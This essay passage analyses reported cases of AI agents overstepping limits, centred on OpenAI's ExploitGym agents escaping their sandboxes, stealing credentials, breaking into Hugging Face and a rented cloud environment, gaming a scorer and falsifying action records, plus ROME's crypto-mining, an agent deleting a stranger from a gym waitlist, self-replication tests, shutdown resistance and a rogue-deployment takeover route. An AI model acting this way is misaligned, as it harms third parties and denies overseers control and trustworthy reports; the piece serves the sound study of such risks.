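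A model that doesn't try to gain power in a test might have no inclination to, but it might also be unable to or have recognised the test. *SysAdmin* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary computer administration tasks, tries to distinguish a lack of inclination from the other two explanations. In each task, gaining more power would be useful to the model but is not part of the goal. Judges score what the model sets out to do, whether or not it succeeds, and the researchers check its written reasoning for obvious signs that it has recognised the test.

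### Taking computing power

The clearest report of an AI system using computing power for an unapproved purpose is in *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced Alibaba's ROME model. An Alibaba team was using reinforcement learning to train ROME to do programming tasks as an agent. Early one morning, the company's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers.

The researchers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several runs. The team then compared the firewall's records with its own and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. It also found from the logs that the agent itself had started the actions that caused the traffic.

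In one case, the agent had opened a connection to a machine outside Alibaba. Such a connection can give an outsider remote access even when a firewall blocks incoming traffic. The team also found that the agent had used graphics chips to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital money by doing calculations. The agent was not asked to do either of these things, and its tasks did not require them.

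Like the system in the scenario, ROME acted without being asked and crossed the boundary of its sandbox. But it mined cryptocurrency on chips that Alibaba had already assigned to its training, and the team does not report that it took over more machines. The mining also diverted computing power from training, whereas the system in the scenario takes more computing power to finish its task faster. The team described the behaviour as "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, but other researchers dispute what the case shows. The team does not report how often the behaviour occurred.

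### An everyday request

In another case, an AI agent exceeded its bounds during ordinary use. Australia's ABC News reported on 10 August 2026 that a man named Andrew had asked an AI assistant to book him into gym classes. The assistant was OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act for its user. According to Willison (2026), the model was Claude Opus 4.6.

According to the ABC's report, quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), the agent took only minutes to find a way to book classes several weeks ahead, well beyond what the gym was supposed to allow. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, so he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent tested whether it could cancel other people's places and removed the person who was first on the list, which moved Andrew up to third. A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD,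 2026) adds that the agent could not reverse the change.

The agent had little security to bypass in what Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called the country's first known autonomous AI hack. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the booking software never checked whether a reservation belonged to the person cancelling it. Andrew hadn't asked the agent to remove anyone, but it could only move him up the list if somebody else moved down or left it.

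The case doesn't involve computing power, but it illustrates Russell's point about side effects. The instruction concerned Andrew's place on the list and didn't mention the other customers, and the agent harmed one of them. The published details seem to come mainly from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, and from the messages the agent sent him.

### Why copying is harder outside a laboratory

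To run elsewhere, a leading closed model would have to get its weights off its developer's servers or recreate them. None of the Claude or GPT models in Palisade's tests did either, nor did the models in the incidents that Anthropic reported. In late 2026, the need to obtain these weights is still the strongest obstacle to a leading model copying itself. It would not stop such a model from installing an open-weight model, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, but the installed model would have different abilities and perhaps different goals.

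Even a large model's weights can be copied in minutes or hours. Those of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, which would take about 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second, or more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent avoided the transfer by downloading the same weights from Hugging Face, a public host of many open-weight models, which the researchers had not suggested.

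Suitable hardware is harder to find. Qwen3.5-122B needs two H100 chips, and few servers reachable from the internet have comparable hardware. Qwen3.6-27B had a higher success rate and needs only one A100, an older chip that costs one or two dollars an hour to rent. Air and colleagues estimate that models the size of Qwen3.6-27B can also run on a powerful home graphics card. The shortage of suitable machines still limits how far a copy could spread, but less than it did for earlier models.

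Palisade told its agents which server to attack. Outside the experiment, an agent would have to find machines with both the right hardware and an exploitable flaw. Air and colleagues thought finding them would probably be the main bottleneck, and they did not test it. The incidents of July 2026 weaken the assumption that models need researchers to plant flaws for them, because Claude got into real systems through weak passwords. But it didn't install a model on any of those systems, so nobody has shown that an agent can find a steady supply of suitable machines.

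Real networks also have monitoring, and copying leaves traces, such as a large data transfer or a sudden rise in the use of graphics chips. Alibaba's firewall caught ROME through such traces. Air and colleagues point out that this activity looks normal in companies that work with AI, and that agents used different transfer methods in different runs. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while they cite a typical detection time of ten days for businesses. Anthropic identified its incidents when it reviewed its past test runs. Monitoring remains a serious obstacle where somebody watches closely and can respond within the hour, but it is a much smaller one elsewhere.

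Palisade built a simulator to show how fast copies could multiply if none of these obstacles existed. Using Claude Opus's success rate, the simulator produced 13,000 simulated copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. That is a doubling about every 53 minutes. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets as weakly defended as those in the experiment, so Palisade presents the result as an upper limit, not a forecast.

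In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts worry more about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar hacking techniques than about an AI system acting on its own. A criminal can supply much of what an independent system would lack, including a list of targets, rented hardware and a model whose weights are already public.

The table below sets the published cases against the steps of the scenario.

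| Step | When told to | Unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | Claude helped find a buffer overflow in FreeBSD. Several models found planted flaws. | Claude Opus 4.6 found a missing check in a gym's booking software while carrying out a user's request. |
| Reach the sandbox's host | No case described above is clearly of this kind. | o1 did so in 2024 through an interface left open by mistake. An OpenAI agent gained root access on a host in 2026. |
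| Make an unauthorised connection to the outside | No case described above. | ROME opened one during training. |
| Enter other people's systems | Models broke into test servers with planted flaws. | Claude entered real systems, but during an exercise in which it had been told to attack invented ones. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. |
| Copy its own weights and run them | Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 9 of 10 trials on its own device. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of runs that included a break-in. | Only in staged tests. In one, researchers had told the system to keep running. |
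| Install a different model | Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs. | No case described above. |
| Use computing power without permission | Copies ran on the chips of test servers. | ROME mined cryptocurrency on chips assigned to its training. |
| Copy itself to more machines to finish an unrelated task sooner | No case described above. | No case described above. |

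## What did OpenAI's agents do in July 2026?

Of the cases in the table, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 went furthest without anyone asking for it. It began as a hacking test at OpenAI.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it or OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that the agents were its own and published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, released a separate investigation with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR. Redwood Research and METR are independent research groups.

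### The test and its impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, is a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each names a vulnerability in a target program, and the agent has to turn it into a working attack. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden flag. The agents were told that they could use only the named vulnerability and that any other approach would count as a failure.

Some tasks were accidentally impossible. In these, the assigned flaw was real, but no attack using it could reach the flag. After hours of work, one agent concluded that its target program threw away everything the flaw produced.

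ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30 to 40 percent of the targets have this problem. OpenAI found that no model had ever given a correct answer to 198 of the tasks, or 22 percent. Both figures can be right only if models have sometimes retrieved a flag in an unintended way.

The 198 impossible tasks explain much of what followed. Ninety-three percent of the tasks that agents later discussed on their message board came from this group, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

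About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model of similar size. OpenAI had trained the internal model to keep working on a task for a long time and to collaborate with other agents, and did not intend to release it. As far as Greenblatt and the METR researchers could tell, nobody had built the internal model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour.

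OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with dangerous hacking. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its products, and without the second model that reviews risky actions. They had no direct internet connection, but they could install software from an internal package store, a server that kept copies of outside software.

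### Warning signs from May to July

Agents had been misusing the package store for two months. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents it could only reach online. It tried to get internet access through the store and failed. On 12 May another agent was missing a protein database file it needed. It left a note in the store for any agent that might have the file, and by the next day others had found such notes and were writing their own. By 26 May agents had used the store to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI had seen some of this activity.

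Training had rewarded similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up, copied the original into its answer and earned a reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but its tools couldn't set the time. It gave itself root access to the machine, changed the time and also earned a reward.

When OpenAI later reviewed the agents' written reasoning, it found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the internal model. Total unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the agents carried this over from training with an official collaboration tool.

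On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package store. A monitoring alert the next day led OpenAI's staff to the test, but the on-call responders advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The agents' traffic continued until the store failed late on 4 July.

OpenAI then took the store offline, replaced it with a new one and fixed the flaw that had given the agents control. OpenAI said the message board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for handling incidents. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings.

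### From one request for help to 1,200 agents

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, each in its own sandbox, and let many of them run for days. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from each other. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that others were using the same package store and left a message there asking for ideas. Within six hours, 76 agents had posted almost 2,000 more. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

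Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board. "Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 agents, so the 1,200 that used it were at most 6 percent of the total. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part if they had harder tasks or worked on them for longer.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without solving it. They didn't simply submit the flags, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got each flag. In their reasoning, agents called themselves "poisoned" once they saw a flag they hadn't earned, because they expected the scorer to find it in their records and disqualify them.

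The agents were wrong about this. Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra understood that OpenAI's version of the test did not include such a check, so the agents could have got a perfect score with the flags they already had. Most of what the agents did next, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get past this nonexistent check.

On 9 July a new agent appeared on the board with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. It took over the founder's notes and began assigning work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and many of the agents that received them passed work on to others.

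Some agents built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack, to use in place of the originals. Others tried to find out how the automated scorer ran. Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their actions, apparently to fool the scorer rather than people.

Some agents gave up their own runs to help the rest. The coordinators looked for volunteers with little of their budget left and asked them to try experiments that might end their runs. One agent announced such an experiment and never reported back, and the others soon warned everyone not to repeat it. A second agent hesitated to give up its remaining budget, but agreed after another argued that the result would help hundreds of others. We would not expect this from agents with a strong drive to survive, although many of the volunteers thought they were already disqualified and so had little to lose.

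### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents reached the internet again early on 8 July, less than two days after OpenAI replaced the package store. They exploited another flaw in its software, which its developer did not know about. On the morning of 9 July, the board's founder came across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face. It held records of another AI model's attempts at CyberGym, a hacking test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The founder asked whether any agent had login details for the site.

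On 10 July another agent found working login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the agent extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in, and by about 16:00 UTC one of them was running its own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

Over 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. About 700 agents took part in all. By that afternoon, the attack accounted for roughly 60 percent of the messages and files on the board. Most of the 533 agents had come to the board looking for a way to cheat, so the 90 percent figure is not an estimate of how many of the tens of thousands of agents would have joined if they had found the board.

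According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and gained root access on at least one machine. They also took login details for internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. According to its later technical account, quoted in *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, the attackers were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. The company recovered about 17,600 of their actions, the earliest from 9 July.

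### A cloud environment that someone else was renting

The agents also took over a computing environment that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, was using to run a CyberGym application. They began running commands there on 9 July and soon had root access there. Modal confirmed that they had not compromised its own platform.

The agents used this rented environment mainly to get around limits on their internet access. Hugging Face rejected some requests that came from OpenAI's servers, and the package store could pass on only certain kinds of traffic. The agents used the environment to do online research, test login details, send requests to Hugging Face, connect to its private network and download a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file.

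As in the scenario, the agents took control of another computer because it helped with their task. It gave them a better connection, which they had lacked, but none of the accounts describes them using it for heavy computation or running a model on it.

### How it ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that the METR and Redwood analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by then or soon afterwards. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they do not know why.

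Activity fell sharply, and on 13 July Hugging Face shut out the agents that remained. Some didn't recognise this as a defence. One reasoned that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with the help of AI models that sort through security data. When it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It used an open-weight model instead. OpenAI had switched off similar safeguards for the agents that carried out the attack.

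OpenAI still did not know that its agents were involved. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later agents, some of them running on a different internal model, broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. This set off an alert, and OpenAI began to shut down ExploitGym the same day.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how OpenAI found out. On 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, OpenAI asked it to cancel Hugging Face login details that OpenAI had found in its investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them after finding the same details in its own investigation. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the internal model.

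### What the investigators could see

Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, but almost all of their data came from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the assignment as covering only 7 to 13 July.

Under either description, the investigation left out the training runs in May and the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July. The agreement also excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and how much damage the agents did. OpenAI's own report is the main source on those questions.

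OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published investigation. The investigators state that, apart from the removals they note, the company removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigators worked from the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which record what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote down. The first transcripts OpenAI selected covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity, so the company later supplied a much larger set. To test whether that set was complete, the investigators searched it for the agents that had sent 100 random messages, and found the likely sender of 99.

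Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far too much for three people to read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the analysis. Sol made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was describing. They did not notice it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. They could not run the internal model because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

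These limits affect some results more than others. The message count comes from fairly simple searches of the board itself. The figure of 700 attackers and the findings about the agents' motives depend on how GPT-5.6 Sol read and sorted the transcripts.

### The agents' stated reasons

In its first statement, OpenAI wrote that its models had broken in "to obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database". Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

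This fits what the agents believed. They could already generate the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. They thought they needed to make a flag look as if they had earned it, and records of other runs on Hugging Face might show them how the scorer judged that.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol examine the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment, on the morning of 11 July. Most agents gave more than one reason for joining.

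| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, its code or access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the target program | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

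When limited to one main reason per agent, the model chose the scorer for about 60 percent of agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 percent. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and they found the two motives hard to tell apart. An agent looking for records of earlier attempts might have been trying to find a solution or to learn how the scorer had treated one.

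OpenAI's first account was therefore incomplete but not entirely wrong. Its August report still describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. The first agent to run commands on Hugging Face's servers later became one of the main coordinators. It reasoned that old records might contain something new and that it had plenty of budget left to help others.

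The agents often recognised that they were doing something the test did not allow. The investigators checked 10 to 30 transcripts and found strong evidence of this, and no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Ethical doubts sometimes changed what an agent did. One agent decided the activity was malicious and did not take part. Another chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen login details.

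In another case, an agent had found a way to send email from the rented cloud environment and considered asking a dataset's owner for access. It put the idea to the board first, and dropped it after a second agent objected that this would be social engineering. Both agents accepted a rule against deceiving a stranger by email, even though they were taking part in a break-in at a company.

Such restraint was rare. In all the transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human what was going on, and none in which an agent tried to. Some of these agents thought it was not their task or saw no way to do it. Others posted their concerns on the message board instead.

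### The incident and the five steps

The incident differs most from the cancer scenario in the agents' goal. OpenAI had told its agents to attack a program, so breaking into things was already part of their work, whereas a team looking for a cancer cure would give no such instruction.

The events of May come closer to the scenario, because agents given the harmless, ordinary tasks of completing a spreadsheet and finding a protein file went beyond what OpenAI had allowed. On 13 May the agent looking for the protein file searched Hugging Face with a login token that someone else had left exposed. It already had permission to use the internet, so it did not have to escape from anything. Both incidents were much smaller than the attack in July.

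In the second step, the system learns how its own computer works. OpenAI's agents understood a good deal about the machinery around them. They noticed other agents on the same network, and some realised that they could edit the log files in their sandboxes without changing either their own memory or the records that a scorer would probably use. But most of their plans were based on a false belief about the scorer itself, so an agent can break out of a sandbox without an accurate model of its situation.

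The agents completed the third step on 9 July, when two of them independently gained root access on the virtual machines that hosted their sandboxes. But the way out was the flaw in the package store. Other agents had used it to reach the internet the day before, and the second of the two had to use it too.

At the fourth step, network reach, the agents had more access than the scenario requires. They could use outside websites, the rented cloud environment and eventually Hugging Face's internal systems.

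The fifth step did not happen, as far as anyone has reported. No account from OpenAI, Hugging Face or the METR and Redwood investigators describes an agent copying a model's weights or starting a copy of itself on another machine. OpenAI's technical report mentions weights only to describe how the company locked them down afterwards.

The agents placed small control programs on Hugging Face's servers, but the models that decided what to do kept running at OpenAI. The phrase "self-migrating command-and-control" in Hugging Face's disclosure refers to the channel through which the agents controlled the machines they had broken into, not to the models themselves.

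An agent could have tried to copy weights without it being reported. The METR and Redwood investigators ran twelve searches of their transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, but none for copying weights. They also had no transcripts from the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July, when an attempt might have been easier.

The agents may also have had little reason to copy themselves. In the scenario, the system copies itself so that many copies can work on the problem at once. OpenAI had already started tens of thousands of agents, and nearly all of those in the attack ran on the same model. The agents in the attack found each other and divided up the work, which gave them much of the benefit of extra copies.

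## Is this instrumental convergence or something simpler?

OpenAI's agents took over other people's computers because they expected this to help them pass a test. That looks like instrumental convergence, but there are simpler explanations for why AI systems do things they aren't allowed to do. It matters which explanation is right because each leads to a different prediction about what the same system would do on another task, such as looking for a cancer cure.

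### Four explanations

The cancer scenario relies on reasoning from a goal to its means, such as more access or more computing power.

Reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, can happen without such reasoning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that has simply learned to mark difficult software tests to be skipped. They distinguish this from reward-seeking, in which a model acts on a belief it has formed about what its grader rewards.

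Overstepping may also be a habit. Training reinforces actions that worked, and the system then repeats similar actions where they serve no purpose. Steinhardt's 2023 story about the model that collects physics facts begins with such a habit. The model's developers train it to look up information that helps with a task, but only when a request calls for it. A language model tends to continue the pattern of the preceding text, so after weeks of searching, the model's long record of searches outweighs its safety training. It then infers that it could collect facts faster with more computers.

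The habit explains only part of this story. A model that just continued its earlier pattern would keep looking up facts. Breaking into a computer for the first time departs from that pattern, so the model must also have reasoned about how to achieve its goal.

In another of Steinhardt's stories, a government trains a model to run copies of itself on hijacked computers during a cyberattack. Some copies lose the restriction to the chosen target and spread everywhere. They need no further goal, because training rewarded the copying directly. Steinhardt found this story more plausible than the one about physics.

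Finally, people may have written the instructions badly. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examined a test in which models had resisted being shut down. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning suggested that it was misguidedly trying to finish what it treated as its main task. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance stopped.

| Explanation | If the task changes | If permission is available | If cheating brings no benefit |
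|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from goal to means | The system oversteps only where extra access or resources would help | It asks, if asking works about as well | It stops cheating, but may still take resources that help with the real task |
| Reward hacking | It looks for weaknesses in whatever scores the new task | It may cheat anyway, if honest work is less likely to score well | It stops once it learns this |
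| Learned habit | It oversteps on tasks that resemble its training, even to no purpose | It often doesn't ask, unless training rewarded asking | It carries on, at least for a while |
| Badly specified instruction | Its behaviour depends on the wording of the new instruction | It takes the permitted route once the instruction makes the limits clear | It carries on if it thinks the instruction calls for it |

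### Testing the explanations on the July incident

A badly specified instruction is the weakest explanation. OpenAI had told the agents that only the named vulnerability counted, and one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The impossible tasks were a flaw in the test, but they didn't make its rules unclear.

The agents' general instructions still seem to have mattered. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1 percent of its previous level when the model ran with the standing instructions and harness from Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Those instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds. The experiments changed the instructions and the harness together, so they don't show how much of the drop came from the instructions.

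Reward hacking fits the agents' aim, and it also fits how they treated the flags they could already generate. They expected the scorer to reject those flags, so they held them back and looked for a cheat that would work. Agents with a blind habit of handing in stolen answers would have submitted the flags whatever they expected the scorer to do.

But some of what the agents did cannot be explained as an attempt to raise their own scores. Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra found that some agents left behind small programs that would report on the scorer after the agents had submitted their answers. The reports came too late to help the agents that sent them, and a malfunction in the programs could have made those agents fail their tasks. One agent described its contribution as altruistic.

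Habits from training help explain this, since OpenAI had trained the internal model to collaborate with other agents. The company's review of its training runs also found that agents probed their surroundings most when the tools or internet access they expected were missing. An agent given an impossible ExploitGym task was in a similar position.

OpenAI does not report that training ever rewarded breaking into another company, so the attack was probably more than the repetition of a learned action. But it was not entirely new, because on 26 May agents in an unrelated research run had set up a relay for internet traffic on Hugging Face, using login tokens that the site's users had left exposed.

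The strongest evidence of reasoning from goal to means is that agents dropped plans that no longer served their goal. One agent considered interfering with the scoring process but abandoned the idea because it estimated that this would help in less than 5 percent of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20 percent. The board's leading coordinator had hoped that Hugging Face's servers were connected to the programs the agents had to attack. When other agents found no connection, the coordinator appeared to lose interest in the break-in.

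On 10 July, the day before they broke into Hugging Face's servers, the agents also requested access to restricted datasets there. They got into a few, while other requests went unanswered. This resembles the best plan in the drug-search example, which was to ask first and break out after a refusal. It is not a clean test of the effect of permission, because the agents already had other people's login details by then and used some of them to make requests.

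These explanations are compatible because they answer different questions. Reward hacking describes the agents' goal, which was a passing score. Reasoning about means explains how pursuing that goal led them to another company's servers, and training helps explain why they did it so readily. Access and resources can be useful for getting a passing score, just as they can be for curing cancer. The incident is therefore a case of instrumental reasoning, even though the goal was only to cheat on a test.

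It is weaker evidence of convergence, because nearly all the agents had the same goal. The goals varied somewhat more in May, when agents that needed a spreadsheet's source documents or a protein file also sought access they didn't have. But agents with similar training may share habits as well as reasoning, and either could explain even this pattern.

### Testing them on ROME

ROME, the Alibaba model that mined cryptocurrency during training, is harder to explain. If it was reasoning about how to reach a goal, the money or its connection to an outside machine should have helped with a programming task, but its developers do not report that it used either for that purpose. When they call the behaviors "instrumental side effects", they assume a link to some goal that they have not shown.

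The mining was reward hacking only if it raised ROME's score, and there is no published evidence that it did. There is also no published instruction that ROME could have misread as a request to mine.

A habit is the easiest explanation to fit, because the violations recurred across several runs and a habit can persist where it has no use. But it also rules out the least, so the developers would have to support it by showing where the habit came from, such as an earlier task that rewarded similar commands. Without that or a record of ROME's reasoning, we can tell from this case that an agent can misuse computing power, but not why it does.

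### Experiments that could separate them

Højmark and colleagues devised a way to tell whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader preferred one style of programming and the model's developer preferred another. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

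grader gap = (share of answers in style A when the grader prefers A and the developer prefers B) − (share in style A when the grader prefers B and the developer prefers A).

For example, if the shares were 80 and 30 percent, the gap would be 50 percentage points. The gap would be near zero for a model that ignored both preferences and negative for one that sided with the developer.

The researchers applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. The gaps stayed small when the documents set the developer against the user, or either of them against a fictional EU law. In two tests of honesty, the later version's behaviour also depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

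As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured the gap in an open-weight model that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. On one programming style, the gap averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. It changed far less in a second model that had learned reward hacking less strongly.

This method can distinguish a model that pursues reward from one with a fixed habit, because only the first should change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change. No published experiment has applied it to OpenAI's internal model, and a preference for one programming style is very different from a break-in.

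*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler set-up for testing whether unclear instructions are to blame. Researchers can tell the model that it is taking a reward-hacking test, that a certain action would count as misaligned, and that they don't want it to take that action. If the model takes the action anyway, misunderstanding is no longer a good explanation. The results are still hard to interpret, because they partly reflect which interpretation of the situation a model tends to favor.

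For the cancer scenario, the most useful experiment would give the same agents several versions of a harmless research task. Extra computers would speed up the work in some versions and make no difference in others. Some agents would be able to ask for more machines, and some would know that nobody was going to score their results. Agents that wanted computers as a means of doing the task would seek them only where they helped. Agents with a habit of seeking access would also seek computers where they made no difference. Agents that cared only about a score would have little reason to seek them when nobody was scoring the results.

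Outsiders have not had the access they would need to explain the July incident. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. By then, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

### Had the agents gone rogue?

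The day after OpenAI acknowledged its role, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said in an article by Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. He thought the system had got out by cheating. He was struck by how it combined several vulnerabilities and kept going into a live system, though he did not think it had invented a new kind of hacking.

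Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that it was fair to call the model "rogue" if that meant it had gone far beyond what OpenAI intended, not that it had developed malicious goals. Hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. OpenAI later described its models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

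Woodward was right that the agents showed no sign of rebellion or malice, but they did not simply do what OpenAI asked. He spoke five weeks before the detailed reports, which showed that many agents knew they were breaking the rules.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, reached a much more alarming conclusion. Writing for herself and not for METR, she called the incident a major warning, and possibly the last one this clear. She had expected to find a few agents trying to steal answers. Instead she found more than a thousand that cooperated on long projects, passed work to one another and made sacrifices for each other.

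The agents' efforts to falsify their records also worried Cotra. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, and the agents meant to fool the automated scorer. But people reviewing the agents' conduct would have relied on the same records.

She compared all this with a typical reward hack from six months earlier, in which a single agent might change a test to make it pass. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from that kind of hack to a full AI takeover that would begin with control of an AI company.

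Some readers took her to be forecasting a takeover within six months, and at the end of August she added an explanation. She forecasts that by about the end of February 2027, the leading agents will probably be *able* to set up a rogue deployment, meaning agents that keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge or consent. A takeover would come later, if at all. The hidden agents would first have to weaken the company's monitoring and draw in newer, more capable models. The company would hand over more and more of its work, including the development of its next models, to systems the agents controlled. If governments and armed forces also depended on those systems by then, the agents might be able to seize power over them.

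Cotra has strong evidence for a sharp increase in scale and cooperation. But her "more than halfway" is a personal judgement, and nobody has a way to measure it. The remaining steps may also be the hardest.

### From a test to lasting power

The agents in July were trying to pass a test that would end within days, and there is no evidence that any of them planned beyond it. An agent that cares only about its current score has little reason to build up power for later.

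A project can outlast the agents that work on it, though. The message board's founder handed its notes to a successor, and after 13 July a later group of agents found the board and adopted methods the first group had developed. In June, agents had also created administrator accounts on the package store, and these accounts would have remained after the agents' runs ended. The agents did not need long-term goals to do any of this, but the project they passed on was still mainly to cheat on a test.

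The agents had no durable copies outside OpenAI's reach either, so the company could stop them once it knew what they were doing. Cotra's route to a takeover does not need such copies, because a rogue deployment inside the company could use the weights and chips already there as long as nobody noticed it. This route depends more on concealment than on escape, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents reasoned about hiding from people.

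There is also no published evidence that the agents resisted being switched off, and some even ended their own runs to help others. In staged tests, however, models have resisted shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, several of which, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. How often they did so depended on how strongly and clearly they were told to allow shutdown, which fits Google DeepMind's finding. A model that avoids shutdown to complete its task is still treating survival as an instrumental goal, even if a clearer instruction would stop it.

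A goal as narrow as a high score could in theory lead an AI to seek lasting power. People can correct a score, change the scoring rules or end the test, so a sufficiently capable system might find that controlling those people was the surest way to keep its score high. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* examines how motives centred on performing well in training and tests might lead to human disempowerment, and describes its analysis as speculative.

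One reader of a related post on the Redwood Research blog objected to using the July incident as evidence for this whole chain. The agents pursued a goal to an extreme in one test, but the incident didn't show that they had a lasting goal they would carry into other situations, or a lasting drive for power. The reader wrote before OpenAI published its full report, but that report contains no evidence of either.

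### Harm from a narrow goal

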